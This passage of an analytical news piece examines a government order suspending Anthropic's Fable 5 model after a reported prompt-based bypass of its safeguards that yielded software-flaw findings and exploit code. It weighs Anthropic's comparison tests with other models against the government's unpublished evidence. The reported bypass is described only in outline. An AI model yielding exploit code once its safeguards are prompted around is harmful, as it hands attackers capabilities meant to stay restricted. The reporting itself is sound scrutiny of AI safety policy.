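The government's case began with the source of the warning, which Sacks described as a highly credible partner of both sides. Anthropic itself said that Mythos-class models were better at finding and exploiting software flaws than anything else on the market. Only safeguards kept the public from using that ability, so if a few prompts could defeat them, waiting might have been dangerous. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

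According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. If true, that would make the case for acting quickly much stronger, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

Anthropic replied that Amazon had found very little. It gave the same tasks to other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5*:

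| Task in Amazon's report | Other models that could do it |
|---|---|
| Find the software flaws | Many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Show how to exploit one of them | All eight tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Kimi K2.7's weights are public, so no order to Anthropic could have kept those abilities from an attacker. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they found.

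These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. If the flaws in the report were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, and the tests wouldn't show what the same prompts might get out of Fable 5 on harder software. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. In its first statement, on June 12, Anthropic also mentioned only that minor, known flaws had been found. It didn't mention the code that showed how to exploit one of them until its account on June 30.

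The government has published no competing tests. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the technical work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Those tests may have come after the order, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, so no second agency had to be persuaded that the flaw was serious.

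The halt disrupted work outside Anthropic. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Security teams in allied countries lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that when others control infrastructure, they can shut it off.

On Friday afternoon, officials had a credible warning about a powerful model, a developer who thought the warning was exaggerated, and no quick way to find out who was right. A pause of a few days to test the bypass on harder targets would have been defensible. An 18-day suspension is much harder to justify on the evidence now public, especially as Anthropic could have run its comparison with weaker models in the first few days. The government may have had better evidence, perhaps about the Chinese-linked group, but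 it has not shown any.
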